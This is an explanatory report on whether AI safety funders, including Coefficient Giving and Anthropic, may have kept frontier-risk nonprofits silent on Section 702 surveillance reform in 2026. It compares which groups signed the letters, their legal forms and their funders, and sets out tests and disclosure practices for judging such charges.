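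A missing signature is weak evidence that a group stayed silent, even when the full list of signatories is public. EFF has a long record on surveillance but did not sign the March, June or August letters, though it signed in November. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) signed in March, August and November but not in June. Judged only by the letters with complete lists, EFF would look as uninterested in Section 702 as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

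EFF has many other publications that show its position. An observer would need to check the websites, lobbying reports and court filings of the five missing groups before calling them silent. Those groups may not have signed the letter because the organizers didn't ask them, the deadline was too short, or they disliked a sentence in it.

A charity's lobbying limit does not convincingly explain a missing signature. Suppose Larkspur's policy director had spent three hours reading the March letter and discussing it with colleagues. At $170,000 a year in pay, benefits and overhead for about 2,000 working hours, that time would have cost about $255, and Larkspur had $80,000 of its lobbying allowance left. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, as a 501(c)(4) organization, had no such limit.

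Secure AI Project does not disclose its donors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*. Its leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, and its policy director also worked there. They may share some of Open Philanthropy's priorities, but their work history doesn't show whether anyone asked them to sign the March letter or why they might have refused. Secure AI Project also concentrates on state bills, so it may simply have left a federal surveillance law to other groups.

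### How civil liberties groups use their legal forms

Demand Progress and the ACLU each pair a 501(c)(4) organization with a charity. The ACLU's membership organization does most of its lobbying, while the ACLU Foundation raises tax-deductible gifts for court cases and public education. EFF and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) are charities, so they must keep their lobbying within the legal limits. All four have campaigned on surveillance for years, so either structure allows it.

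Demand Progress makes the most obvious use of its freedom to lobby. On March 12, before that month's larger letter, it helped organize more than 90 groups to write to Democratic leaders, according to Demand Progress' *Civil Rights, Progressive Leaders to Dems* (2026). In late April the House passed a three-year renewal without the reforms the group wanted. On June 11 Demand Progress and more than 100 other organizations wrote to the 42 House Democrats who had voted for the renewal, according to its *100+ Civil Society Groups Ask Dems to Reject Trump and Support Privacy* (2026). The November letter was also its work.

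Demand Progress also lobbied in person. A *Lobbying Report* (2026) signed on April 20 lists its executive director, Sean Vitka, and four colleagues, along with the Government Surveillance Reform Act and several other bills on Section 702. The group also published a poll in which only 12 percent of voters wanted Congress to renew the law without reforms. The poll is another sign of how much work the group put into one issue, though a campaigning group's own poll is not strong evidence of public opinion. On its website, the group also invites visitors to sign up for petitions and other collective actions.

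EPIC has less freedom to lobby but asks for more detailed reforms than the AI groups. On June 1 it joined other organizations in a letter to Congress about Section 702. EPIC (2026) listed four changes that it considered necessary:

- a court order for searches about Americans
- an end to the data broker loophole
- a revised definition of the companies that the government can compel to help
- stronger rules on outside experts who advise the surveillance court

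The last two would mean little to someone who had not followed the law closely. A frontier-risk organization that wanted to campaign on them would need to hire an expert or rely on a group like EPIC. Signing a letter or publishing an article takes much less time, and the frontier-risk organizations that spoke in 2026 seem to have mostly done that.

EFF can use lawsuits, research and articles. It can also ask its many individual members to call Congress, which doesn't count against its small allowance for grassroots lobbying. Larkspur has few members, so it would gain little from asking them to call.

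### The groups compared

"Not among the signers" in the table refers to the letters of March, June and August 2026. A group with this label may still have made a statement elsewhere.

| Group | Legal form | Main known funders | Strongest surveillance position | Kind of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 501(c)(4), with a related charity | Coefficient Giving, Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action, individuals | Pass the Government Surveillance Reform Act and require warrants | Endorsement of a bill; letter to Congress |
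| Future of Life Institute | Charity | Vitalik Buterin | Don't renew Section 702 without closing the data broker loophole | General principles; letter to Congress |
| Encode | 501(c)(4) | Future of Life Institute, Survival and Flourishing Fund | Same as the Future of Life Institute | Letter to Congress |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Same as the Future of Life Institute | Letter to Congress |
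| Center for AI Safety | Charity | Not confirmed | No position on surveillance law in its March newsletter | Analysis |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 501(c)(4) | Not confirmed | Not among the signers | None confirmed |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Charity | Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others | Not among the signers | None confirmed |
| ControlAI | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not among the signers | None confirmed |
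| Secure AI Project | 501(c)(4) | Does not disclose donors | Not among the signers | None confirmed |
| PauseAI US | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not among the signers | None confirmed |
| Demand Progress | 501(c)(4), with a related charity | Small donors, by its own account | Require court orders for searches and data purchases | Sustained campaign |
| ACLU | 501(c)(4), with a related charity | Members and other donors | Require warrants and close the data broker loophole | Sustained campaign |
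| EPIC | Charity | Individuals, by its own account | Require court orders for searches, with three other reforms | Sustained campaign |
| EFF | Charity | Members and other donors | Require warrants or other court orders for searches | Sustained campaign |

### What so small a sample can establish

Seven of the ten frontier-risk organizations in the table have a confirmed legal form. Two of the four 501(c)(4) organizations asked Congress for a surveillance reform, compared with one of the three charities. If the Center for AI Safety had signed the March letter, the charities would have had the higher rate, two of three. Because one signature could reverse the comparison, it doesn't show that legal form predicts which groups speak.

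The Future of Life Institute signed the lobbying letter on surveillance as a charity, so a group doesn't need to be a 501(c)(4) organization to sign such a letter. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund did not sign, so freedom to lobby doesn't guarantee that a group will join.

Legal form could still matter for expensive campaigns, such as the advertising Larkspur is considering. The table has no evidence on this, because none of the frontier-risk organizations is known to have run such a campaign on surveillance.

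The effect of funding is harder to judge. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Future of Life Institute and Encode all had money from sources other than Coefficient Giving, which fits the idea that a group speaks more freely if it doesn't depend on one funder. Testing that idea would require knowing how much the five missing groups depended on each of their donors, and most of that information isn't public. Causation could also run the other way, since a group with broad interests can appeal to more kinds of donors.

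The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Freedom Track evaluators backed both Encode and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2025. Encode signed the March letter, but the institute did not. The fund's interest in liberty evidently did not lead all its grantees to sign, though the institute also had other funders.

Each group's mission may explain what it said about surveillance better than its tax status or donors do. Americans for Responsible Innovation already described its work as covering current harms and national security before it took a position on Section 702. In 2024, the Future of Life Institute had asked for proposals on concentration of power. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI US focus on stopping or slowing the development of more powerful AI, which a warrant requirement would not do. This explanation fits most of the groups in the table,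 but funding may also have influenced which missions survived.

The groups in the table are also not a random sample. Most are prominent in policy, while many frontier-risk organizations do technical research and seldom comment on any legislation. Adding twenty research groups would make silence on surveillance look much more common but wouldn't help explain why policy groups stay silent.

Demand Progress could make a better test possible by publishing the list of AI groups it asked to sign the March letter. Researchers could then separate the groups that refused from those that never heard about the letter, and ask the ones that refused why. New lobbying reports will also help. Organizations registered to lobby Congress have until January 20, 2027, to report which issues they lobbied on in the last three months of 2026, when the fight over the defense bill took place. If Americans for Responsible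 Innovation lists the Government Surveillance Reform Act, that would be good evidence that it backed its August endorsement with paid lobbying.

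## Judging the charge that funders bought silence

The record of who signed the 2026 surveillance letters doesn't show why other groups didn't sign. Funding is an obvious possible reason, but most critics of AI safety funders accuse them of something else. Some say that funders draw attention away from the harm AI does now and toward harm it might do later. Others object to anonymous donors paying for election campaigns. The charge that funders keep groups quiet about government surveillance is narrower and needs its own evidence, because a donor could hide its name and still want its grantees to campaign for warrant requirements.

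### Present harms and future ones

Many AI safety donors come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, Gebru (2022) accused the movement of driving the research agenda in AI and creating a race to spread harmful systems. Gebru founded the DAIR Institute, which does AI research independently of the large companies.

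Politico extended the charge to Washington in 2023. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created the year before. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and more than $15 million to the RAND Corporation, both of which advise Congress on AI.

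Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared this would lead lawmakers to neglect existing problems such as bias, misinformation and weakened personal privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought Congress gave technology so little attention that it might act only once. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest.

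The people Politico wrote about denied most of this. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said the organization had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that many of its AI policy grantees didn't particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said the program did not pursue particular policy goals or send fellows to particular offices. RAND's spokesman said analysts could and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time.

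Open Philanthropy's grantees did have influence. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a coming White House action, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. But influence on one subject takes attention from another only if attention is as scarce as Venkatasubramanian believed. Section 702 is a poor example of that scarcity because it expires every few years, and Congress has to return to it whatever AI groups are talking about.

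Other critics have drawn different conclusions from Open Philanthropy's funding. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cited the funder's $336 million for AI safety research as a sign of how far the fear of superintelligence shapes spending. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said Open Philanthropy had bought a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work on risks that leaders of both parties recognize. Raji and Sacks agree about the funder's influence but not about what it has crowded out, since Raji wanted Congress to do more about today's systems and Sacks favored light regulation.

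By late 2026 some critics had changed targets. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) blamed the heads of AI companies, whose apocalyptic talk he considered a misdirection. In *Taking AI Safety Seriously*, Hauser (2026) challenged safety advocates and their funders to act as if they believed their own warnings, which he thought would commit them to many other policy positions. His challenge is harder to dismiss than the complaint about distraction, because a group can accept it and still fear extinction.

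### Hidden donors and election spending

The complaint about anonymous money mainly concerns Public First Action, the 501(c)(4) organization that Brad Carson helps lead. A super PAC has to name its donors, but when a 501(c)(4) gives it money, its report lists only that organization.

In April 2026, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* estimated that Public First Action had received at least $5.5 million from undisclosed donors. The group had sent that much to its three super PACs. Its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, whose $20 million could not be used to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from donors the public couldn't identify. The article said this looked bad for a group whose website listed "Accountability and Transparency" first among its AI policy issues.

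Public First Action told Transformer that it did not comment on its donors. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who had openly given $500,000 to one of the PACs, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard." The arrangement is legal and common, but that doesn't help a voter who wants to know who paid for an advertisement.

Public First Action's main opponent, the super PAC Leading the Future, names all its donors but is not fully open either. It funds a nonprofit that does not disclose its own donors, and it took $100,000 from an entity linked to the AI company Perplexity, which may not spend money on elections itself because it is a government contractor.

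By June 30, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, and Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). At least $60 million therefore came from other donors. In the second quarter alone, the nonprofit moved nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

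Anthropic's gift was also widely misunderstood. *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) suggests in its headline that the company was paying for campaigns. When Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million on July 21, it said both gifts were only for public education and policy work and could not be used to elect or defeat candidates at any level of government.

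This restriction is less strict in practice than it sounds. Suppose a group plans to spend $20 million on public education and $10 million on elections. If a company pays for all the education, the group can spend everyone else's money on elections. The company's gift then indirectly helps pay for the campaign, unless the group would have skipped the education without it. The restriction also doesn't cover employees' own money, and Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million to one of the super PACs.

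In September, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (2026) questioned whether groups that warn about AI are independent. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, replied that industry insiders and political groups were promoting many such accusations, though he agreed that any powerful interest group deserves skepticism. The accusations could still be true even if the people promoting them have a motive.

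Hidden donors are almost useless as evidence about surveillance, because nobody can check what they want without knowing their names. They might oppose a warrant requirement, support it, or have no opinion.

### Few critics have made the surveillance charge

No civil liberties group appears to have publicly accused catastrophic-risk funders of keeping their grantees quiet about surveillance. The closest direct statement comes from two researchers at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal. Their paper, *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024), argued that a narrow focus on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had "occluded a much-needed conversation" about how armed forces already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets.

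Khlaaf and her colleagues pointed to the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which made developers report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Almost no existing model passed that threshold, so a military could use a smaller commercial model to pick out targets from personal data without the order requiring anyone to report it. They wanted policymakers to consider removing personal data from commercial models' training data, and perhaps keeping such models out of military systems.

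This is a serious criticism of what policy groups chose to discuss, but it doesn't accuse anyone of paying them to avoid surveillance. Khlaaf and colleagues left open whether the omission was a deliberate concession or an oversight. The criticism also dates from 2024, and at least some frontier-risk organizations have since been willing to work on surveillance with one of their critics. In March 2026, the Future of Life Institute and Encode signed a letter on the subject that the Project On Government Oversight, Stretton's organization, had helped to organize.

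Americans for Responsible Innovation, which went furthest in support of the surveillance bill, has faced nearly the opposite accusation. In August 2026 it published a report asking the government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, cited sources who said the designation would mainly increase surveillance of AI's critics, by helping companies and law enforcement exchange information about them. A group can consistently want warrants for FBI searches and better protection for data centers, but the second policy might undo some of the privacy gained from the first. The group asked for this new information sharing in the same month as it endorsed the surveillance bill, so it was not avoiding the subject of surveillance.

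A frontier-risk organization that wanted to connect surveillance to its usual work could have borrowed an argument from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank. The think tank's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* presents the bill of that name as a practical way to keep AI from concentrating power. It explains that the 2024 law limited some FBI searches but had little effect, because agents can describe most searches as having both a foreign intelligence and a criminal purpose. The new bill would require a warrant whatever the stated purpose. A group that fears an AI-assisted dictatorship could make this case to its funders as part of its existing mission.

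### Anthropic's own stake

Coefficient Giving has no products to sell to the Pentagon. If it discouraged a grantee from working on surveillance, it would probably be because it thought other work mattered more, or that a controversy would take up its donors' time and lose them goodwill. Anthropic sells AI models and wants government customers, so a surveillance law could directly affect its revenue.

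That interest could lead Anthropic to welcome a campaign or to oppose it. A law that stopped agencies from running AI models on purchased records would bind Anthropic's competitors too, so Anthropic would no longer lose contracts by refusing such work. That is a reason to welcome a campaign. But *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists* (Boguslaw, 2026) reports that the company has been hiring for "national security sales" positions to restart its military business. A loud campaign against the intelligence agencies, run by groups known for taking Anthropic's money, might make those sales harder.

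Boguslaw also reported that Anthropic monitors activists who oppose rapid AI development, tries to predict incidents, and sometimes reports people to the police before any crime has occurred. He relied on job advertisements and interviews with its security staff, and the company did not respond to his questions. In one interview, a security manager said that an hour's warning that a protest had moved let executives avoid it. Many large companies would do the same. Reporting people for what they might do is more troubling, and a company that does this has more reason than a foundation to care about rules on collecting personal data.

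There is little evidence that Anthropic has used its gifts to affect what anyone says about surveillance. When Anthropic (2026) announced the first gift on February 12, it cited the danger that people would misuse AI for cyberattacks and weapons, and that models would act outside their users' control. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) reported that Public First Action's priorities included openness by AI companies, export controls on chips, and opposition to overriding state AI laws without a strong federal standard. Those are roughly the causes one would expect Anthropic to support. But the announcement came 12 days before Hegseth set his deadline, so it reveals little about what Anthropic or Public First Action wanted once surveillance was in the news.

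Carson's other organization, Americans for Responsible Innovation, endorsed the surveillance bill in August. If Anthropic wanted Carson to keep quiet about surveillance, it evidently failed. This is only weak evidence in the company's favor, because Americans for Responsible Innovation takes no corporate money and Anthropic may like the bill. The company does not appear to have taken a position on Section 702 itself. Public First Action's advertisements and its questions to candidates would be better evidence. If they covered surveillance in the spring and dropped it after the July gift, that would support the charge that Anthropic bought silence.

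Foundations can have commercial ties too. Politico reported that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, that Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board, and that Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from the investment into his philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. The promise removes the motive of personal profit, but the philanthropy would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (AI Frontiers, 2026) states the suspicion in its title.

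### Testing an accusation

To accuse funders of buying a group's silence is to claim that the group would have spoken if it had had different funders. Nobody can observe that directly, but five kinds of evidence are relevant.

| Test | What would support the accusation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Written restriction | A grant clause that rules out work or statements on surveillance | A general lobbying ban is not aimed at surveillance |
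| Change after a grant | A group drops surveillance work soon after taking the money | The group may have finished the work or lost the person doing it |
| Different funders | Groups that rely on one funder stay quiet while similar groups speak | Funders pick groups that already agree with them |
| Testimony | Someone who was present describes an instruction, or a decision made out of fear | Former staff may hold grudges, and current staff may fear for their jobs |
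| Rival explanations | Priorities, expertise and legal caution don't fit the facts | A defender can always suggest one more explanation |

Politico's account is the best real accusation to test, because it gives names, sums and dates. It concerns present-day harms in general, with privacy as one example, so the question is whether Open Philanthropy's money kept Washington policy staff from addressing those harms.

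**Written restriction.** Politico found no clause that forbade anyone to discuss present harms. It found a document, last updated in August 2022, saying that the fellowship would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The document also said that the fellowship valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. This is some evidence of a preference in hiring, and it is somewhat at odds with the later statement that neither organization screened fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. But the document doesn't restrict what fellows could say once hired. The grant agreements might, but they are not public.

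**Change after a grant.** Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million for work on advanced AI in April 2023. On April 19, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staffers. Despite the suspicious timing, he probably began writing the plan before the grant, since so many staffers had already received it. Alstott and RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, were also both well known in the effective altruism movement. RAND denied that the money had affected its recommendations. This suggests that Open Philanthropy was funding people who already agreed with it.

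**Different funders.** The American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and others held a briefing on AI and civil rights in September 2023, while experts from groups funded by Open Philanthropy were testifying about extinction. But the civil rights groups had chosen their missions long before. CSET is a more informative case because nearly all its money came from Open Philanthropy. Its spokeswoman said some of its researchers still emphasized the harms AI was already doing, which, if true, is evidence against a general ban on discussing them. A better comparison, which Politico didn't make, would be between Horizon's fellows and those of TechCongress, another program that places technology experts in Congress. If both groups of fellows arrived with similar interests and only Horizon's stopped working on privacy, the accusation would be much stronger.

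The critics Politico quoted were describing the network from outside, and none said that Open Philanthropy had told them to avoid a subject. Another news report, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, quotes a biosecurity researcher who called the network "an epic infiltration" and asked to remain anonymous to avoid "blowback from EA-linked funders". This is evidence that at least one person was afraid to criticize the funders, but showing that people were also afraid to discuss surveillance would require separate testimony. Moskovitz's admission of a "chilling effect" in 2024 concerned other subjects too.

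AI safety groups' silence on surveillance may have causes other than funding. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, traces the field's focus on extinction to a small intellectual community that formed in the 2000s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute turned to the danger of superintelligence in 2005, when the field had only a few private donors, so its priority clearly came before the large grants. The paper also describes a preference for technical problems over social ones, and cites critics who call AI safety a "near-monoculture". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* adds that the field long worked privately with researchers, executives and officials. People with those habits might never think of joining a public campaign about the FBI.

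Lack of expertise is another plausible reason for silence, at least on the details of surveillance law. Legal caution is a weaker explanation, because it doesn't account for what a fellow inside a Senate office chose to work on, and a charity can sign a letter for a few hundred dollars' worth of staff time.

Politico's evidence supports the claim that Open Philanthropy chose people who shared its concerns and greatly increased their influence, but it gives little support to the claim that those people would otherwise have spoken up about privacy. The accusation about surveillance is weaker still, because nobody has pointed to a restriction, an abandoned project or a witness. Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed the bill, so there was no effective ban covering every grantee, though a more dependent group could still have been pressured.

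Larkspur can illustrate what would count as convincing evidence. Suppose its board approved the $400,000 surveillance project in November, an officer at its largest funder called the director to complain, and the board canceled the project a week later. Minutes and an email confirming the call would make a strong case, even if every grant agreement said the money was unrestricted. If nobody at Larkspur had ever proposed such a project, a critic would have very little evidence.

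The same tests apply to funders that critics of AI safety tend to like. The MacArthur Foundation also sets the scope of its AI grants. Its *Technology in the Public Interest* lists research on auditing and accountability, and policies that "center public interest considerations". If a MacArthur grantee never mentions extinction, it most likely has other priorities. A critic who accepts that explanation for MacArthur's grantees needs a specific reason to reject it for Coefficient Giving's grantees.

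### What a group can do about suspicion

The simplest response is to publish who pays. After seeing Horizon's arrangements, David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from." Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not give a total for the fellows because the number was still changing. The tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* show that its largest listed grant was $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023. Horizon and Open Philanthropy handled this badly, since the refusals kept the figure private only for a while and made both organizations look as if they had something to hide.

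Tax filings are a poor substitute for a group's own disclosure. They appear late, and several other large entries on Horizon's list are sponsors of donor-advised funds, so the filings don't show who recommended those grants.

Larkspur could do better by listing each large donor with the amount, dates, purpose, and exact wording of any clause on lobbying, publicity or subject matter. If a donor insisted on anonymity, Larkspur could at least state what share of its budget came from unnamed donors. Critics could then check whether any written term stopped it from discussing surveillance, though the list would not reveal phone calls or a director's private worry about renewal. Publishing it might even increase suspicion at first if it showed that one funder supplied half the budget, but it is fair for readers to know that.

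Larkspur could also publish a statement of its scope, with reasons. For example, it might say that it works on risks from the most capable models, and comments on surveillance law only where such models change what the government can do. If Larkspur published this before the Section 702 fight, critics could check whether it had followed its own rule, but if it did so only after someone asked about its silence, the statement would look like an excuse. Even an old and consistent policy doesn't prove independence, because the founders may have chosen the scope with a funder in mind, but publishing the reasons lets people argue about them instead of guessing.

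The most persuasive evidence against the charge is a decision that a group made over its funder's objection. RAND's and CSET's statements to Politico that donors do not control their work are weaker evidence, because any think tank would say that. Suppose a funder's officer wrote to Larkspur calling the surveillance campaign a distraction, and Larkspur went ahead and later published the letter with the officer's permission. That would show that Larkspur had defied a funder's known preference at least once. Americans for Responsible Innovation's endorsement of the surveillance bill doesn't show this, because there is no sign that Coefficient Giving objected to it.

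A critic could reply that Larkspur had cited the one time it resisted and left out the times it gave in. To answer that, Larkspur would need to record every funder request and how the board responded, and let an outsider read all of it. Giving up a grant because of a condition would be stronger evidence, since it costs Larkspur money. But the record would still omit projects that staff never proposed because they assumed a funder would dislike them. Larkspur could learn about those only by asking its staff, preferably in an anonymous survey, and it would then need to publish the answers.

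If critics complain specifically that Larkspur says nothing about surveillance, Larkspur could publish an article on Section 702. That would end the silence, but it would not show whether a funder had approved of the article or would tolerate a $400,000 campaign.
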